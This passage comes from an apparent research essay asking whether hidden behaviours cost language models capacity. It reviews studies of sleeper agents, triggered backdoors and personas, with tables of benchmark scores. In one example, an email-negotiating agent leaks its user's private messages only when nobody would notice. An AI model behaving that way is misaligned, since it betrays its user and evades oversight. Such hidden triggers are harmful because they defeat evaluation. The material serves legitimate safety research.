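The objection is largely right about a schemer with a clear goal and a general ability to plan, but real models may not be organized so neatly. Carlsmith thinks a model's goals might be "a tangled kludge of local heuristics, patterns of attention, impulses". A different goal would then mean different habits in many situations, and storing both sets of habits in one network would be much more like storing two languages.

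Some hidden dispositions also need no long-term goal. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training with rewards can favour a model that follows a rule only where someone would notice a violation. They give the example of an agent that negotiates by email and must never reveal its user's private messages. Suppose one version always obeys the rule, and another breaks it when this would close a deal and nobody would notice:

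| Situation | Always obeys | Obeys only where someone would notice | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone would notice a violation | Forwards nothing | Forwards nothing | None |
| Nobody would notice, and the deal depends on it | Forwards nothing, and the deal stalls | Forwards the messages and closes the deal | More reward for the conditional version |
| Training doesn't score the episode | Forwards nothing | Forwards the messages when it pays | None |

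The conditional version fits the formula with *A*, *B* and *t*. It has an ordinary behaviour, an exception and a test for when the exception applies, and a network could store all three. The fit isn't perfect, because Baum and colleagues describe an agent that weighs the gain from a violation against the penalty. A capable model might work this out each time, in which case the extra work is again mostly reasoning. Their claim is also about what training favours, not which policy a particular run produces.

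Their example is also a reason to doubt the premise that a second policy makes a model perform worse in training. The conditional version earns more reward whenever a deal depends on a violation that nobody notices. It would do worse overall only if the capacity used by the second policy reduced reward by more than that gain, and for a small exception in a large model the reduction is probably tiny.

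### A language, a persona and a goal

A second persona falls between a second language and a second goal. It is a different character the model adopts in some conversations, with its own tone, opinions and habits.

| | Second language | Second persona | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Facts, reasoning and most concepts | All of these, and the language itself | Nearly everything, including knowledge of what the developers want |
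| What is new | Tens of thousands of words, and grammar | Tone, opinions and habits across many topics | The goal, and reasoning about how to serve it |
| What triggers it | Almost any word of the language | An instruction, a name or a topic | A judgement that acting would succeed |
| Practice in training | Constant | Only when the persona appears | The planning gets practice, the betrayal gets none |
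| Main cost | Storage | Storage, probably less than for a language | Reasoning |
| How the language figures fit | Directly | Probably too high | Mostly irrelevant, unless goals consist of many stored habits |

The figures therefore apply best to personas and to exceptions like the one in the email example, and least well to the single-minded schemer that most worries safety researchers.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* provides some evidence on personas. The group tested released models that other researchers had deliberately given unusual behaviours, including some that play a poetic, mathematical or loving character. Most kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions less well than the original models, expressed less coherent preferences and were worse at predicting web text.

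Commenters on the post disputed how much this matters. One pointed out that nobody should expect a model with a poetic character to follow precise instructions as well as before, and that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model. The character models also adopt their new persona by default, rather than only in certain situations. Their scores therefore measure how much a change of persona can disturb a model, not how much capacity two personas need.

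### Do models with a triggered behaviour score lower?

The closest direct evidence comes from models that researchers trained to behave differently when a trigger appears. If storing the extra behaviour takes capacity from everything else, these models should do worse on ordinary tests without the trigger.

The best-known early case is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which studied models whose behavior depended on, for example, the year in the prompt. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) report that scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning shifted by 1 to 6%, some up and some down.

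Small networks should show the largest loss. *Winter Soldier* (2025) compares models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters with and without a secret response of one, five or ten tokens, learned during their main training. Across the nine comparisons, the average score on six tests rose in four cases and fell in five, with changes between −0.5 and +0.35 points. Results weren't consistently better for larger networks or shorter responses. But a ten-token response is a very small second policy. On MMLU, one of the six tests, all the models scored around 25%, which is what guessing would give, so that test couldn't have revealed a loss.

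Larger changes do appear after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can lower scores even without a triggered behaviour. Souly and colleagues gave 100 questions from each of three tests to the original Llama-3.1-8B and to two fine-tuned versions, only one of which had a triggered behaviour:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, no triggered behaviour | Fine-tuned, triggered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
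| ARC Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The version with the triggered behaviour (last column) was 7 to 30 points less accurate than the original model, but the version without it did even worse, so the drop is not evidence that the triggered behaviour reduced accuracy. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop in both versions to the style of the fine-tuning examples, which left the models less able to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. They suggest that the version with the triggered behaviour may have kept more of its ability because its examples were more varied.

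He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured a clear loss in models that tended to follow a hint when the prompt contained one pointing to a wrong answer. Without the hint, the models answered exam questions normally. The team tested them on 200 questions, with and without the hint. The team then tried several ways to remove the behaviour, including fine-tuning on correct answers, an unlearning method that penalised examples of it, and their own method, PEARL.

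| Version | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy without hint | GPT-OSS-20B: correct answers the hint changed | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without hint | Qwen3-4B: correct answers the hint changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 19.8% |
| With triggered behaviour | 45.5% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 71.9% |
| After fine-tuning on correct answers | 57.2% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| After unlearning | 56.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
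| After PEARL | 58.7% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 1.6% |

The triggered behaviour came with a loss of 12 points in the larger model and 7 in the smaller one. With only 200 questions, the 7-point loss could partly be chance.

Damage from the fine-tuning that introduced the behaviour explains the accuracy results in both models better than a shortage of capacity does. Later training may or may not repair such damage. If the behaviour had been taking up capacity the models needed, accuracy should have recovered when the behaviour went away, and only then, but neither model fits that pattern well. In GPT-OSS-20B, unlearning restored nearly all the lost accuracy while the hint still changed 45% of correct answers, far more than in the original model. In Qwen3-4B, PEARL almost eliminated the behaviour, yet accuracy stayed 4 points below the original model's.

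The loss is avoidable in other models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model scored about the same with and without a conditional behaviour on four tests of 100 to 164 questions each.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give biased answers to medical questions when the patient had a particular gender, age or race. They compared two standard training methods, counting only models that reliably showed the bias. Models trained with one method scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher on ordinary medical questions than models trained with the other, on a scale where 1 means as good as the original model.

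They then moved one model's weights part of the way back towards the original. After a fifth of the distance, the biased answers were about as common as before, and they became clearly rarer only after two fifths. Over the whole range they tried, the score on ordinary medical questions rose from 0.82 to 0.97. For all three biases, the models with the best overall scores had weights moved back in this way, and these models still gave the biased answers. At least part of the loss therefore came from weight changes that the triggered behaviour didn't need.
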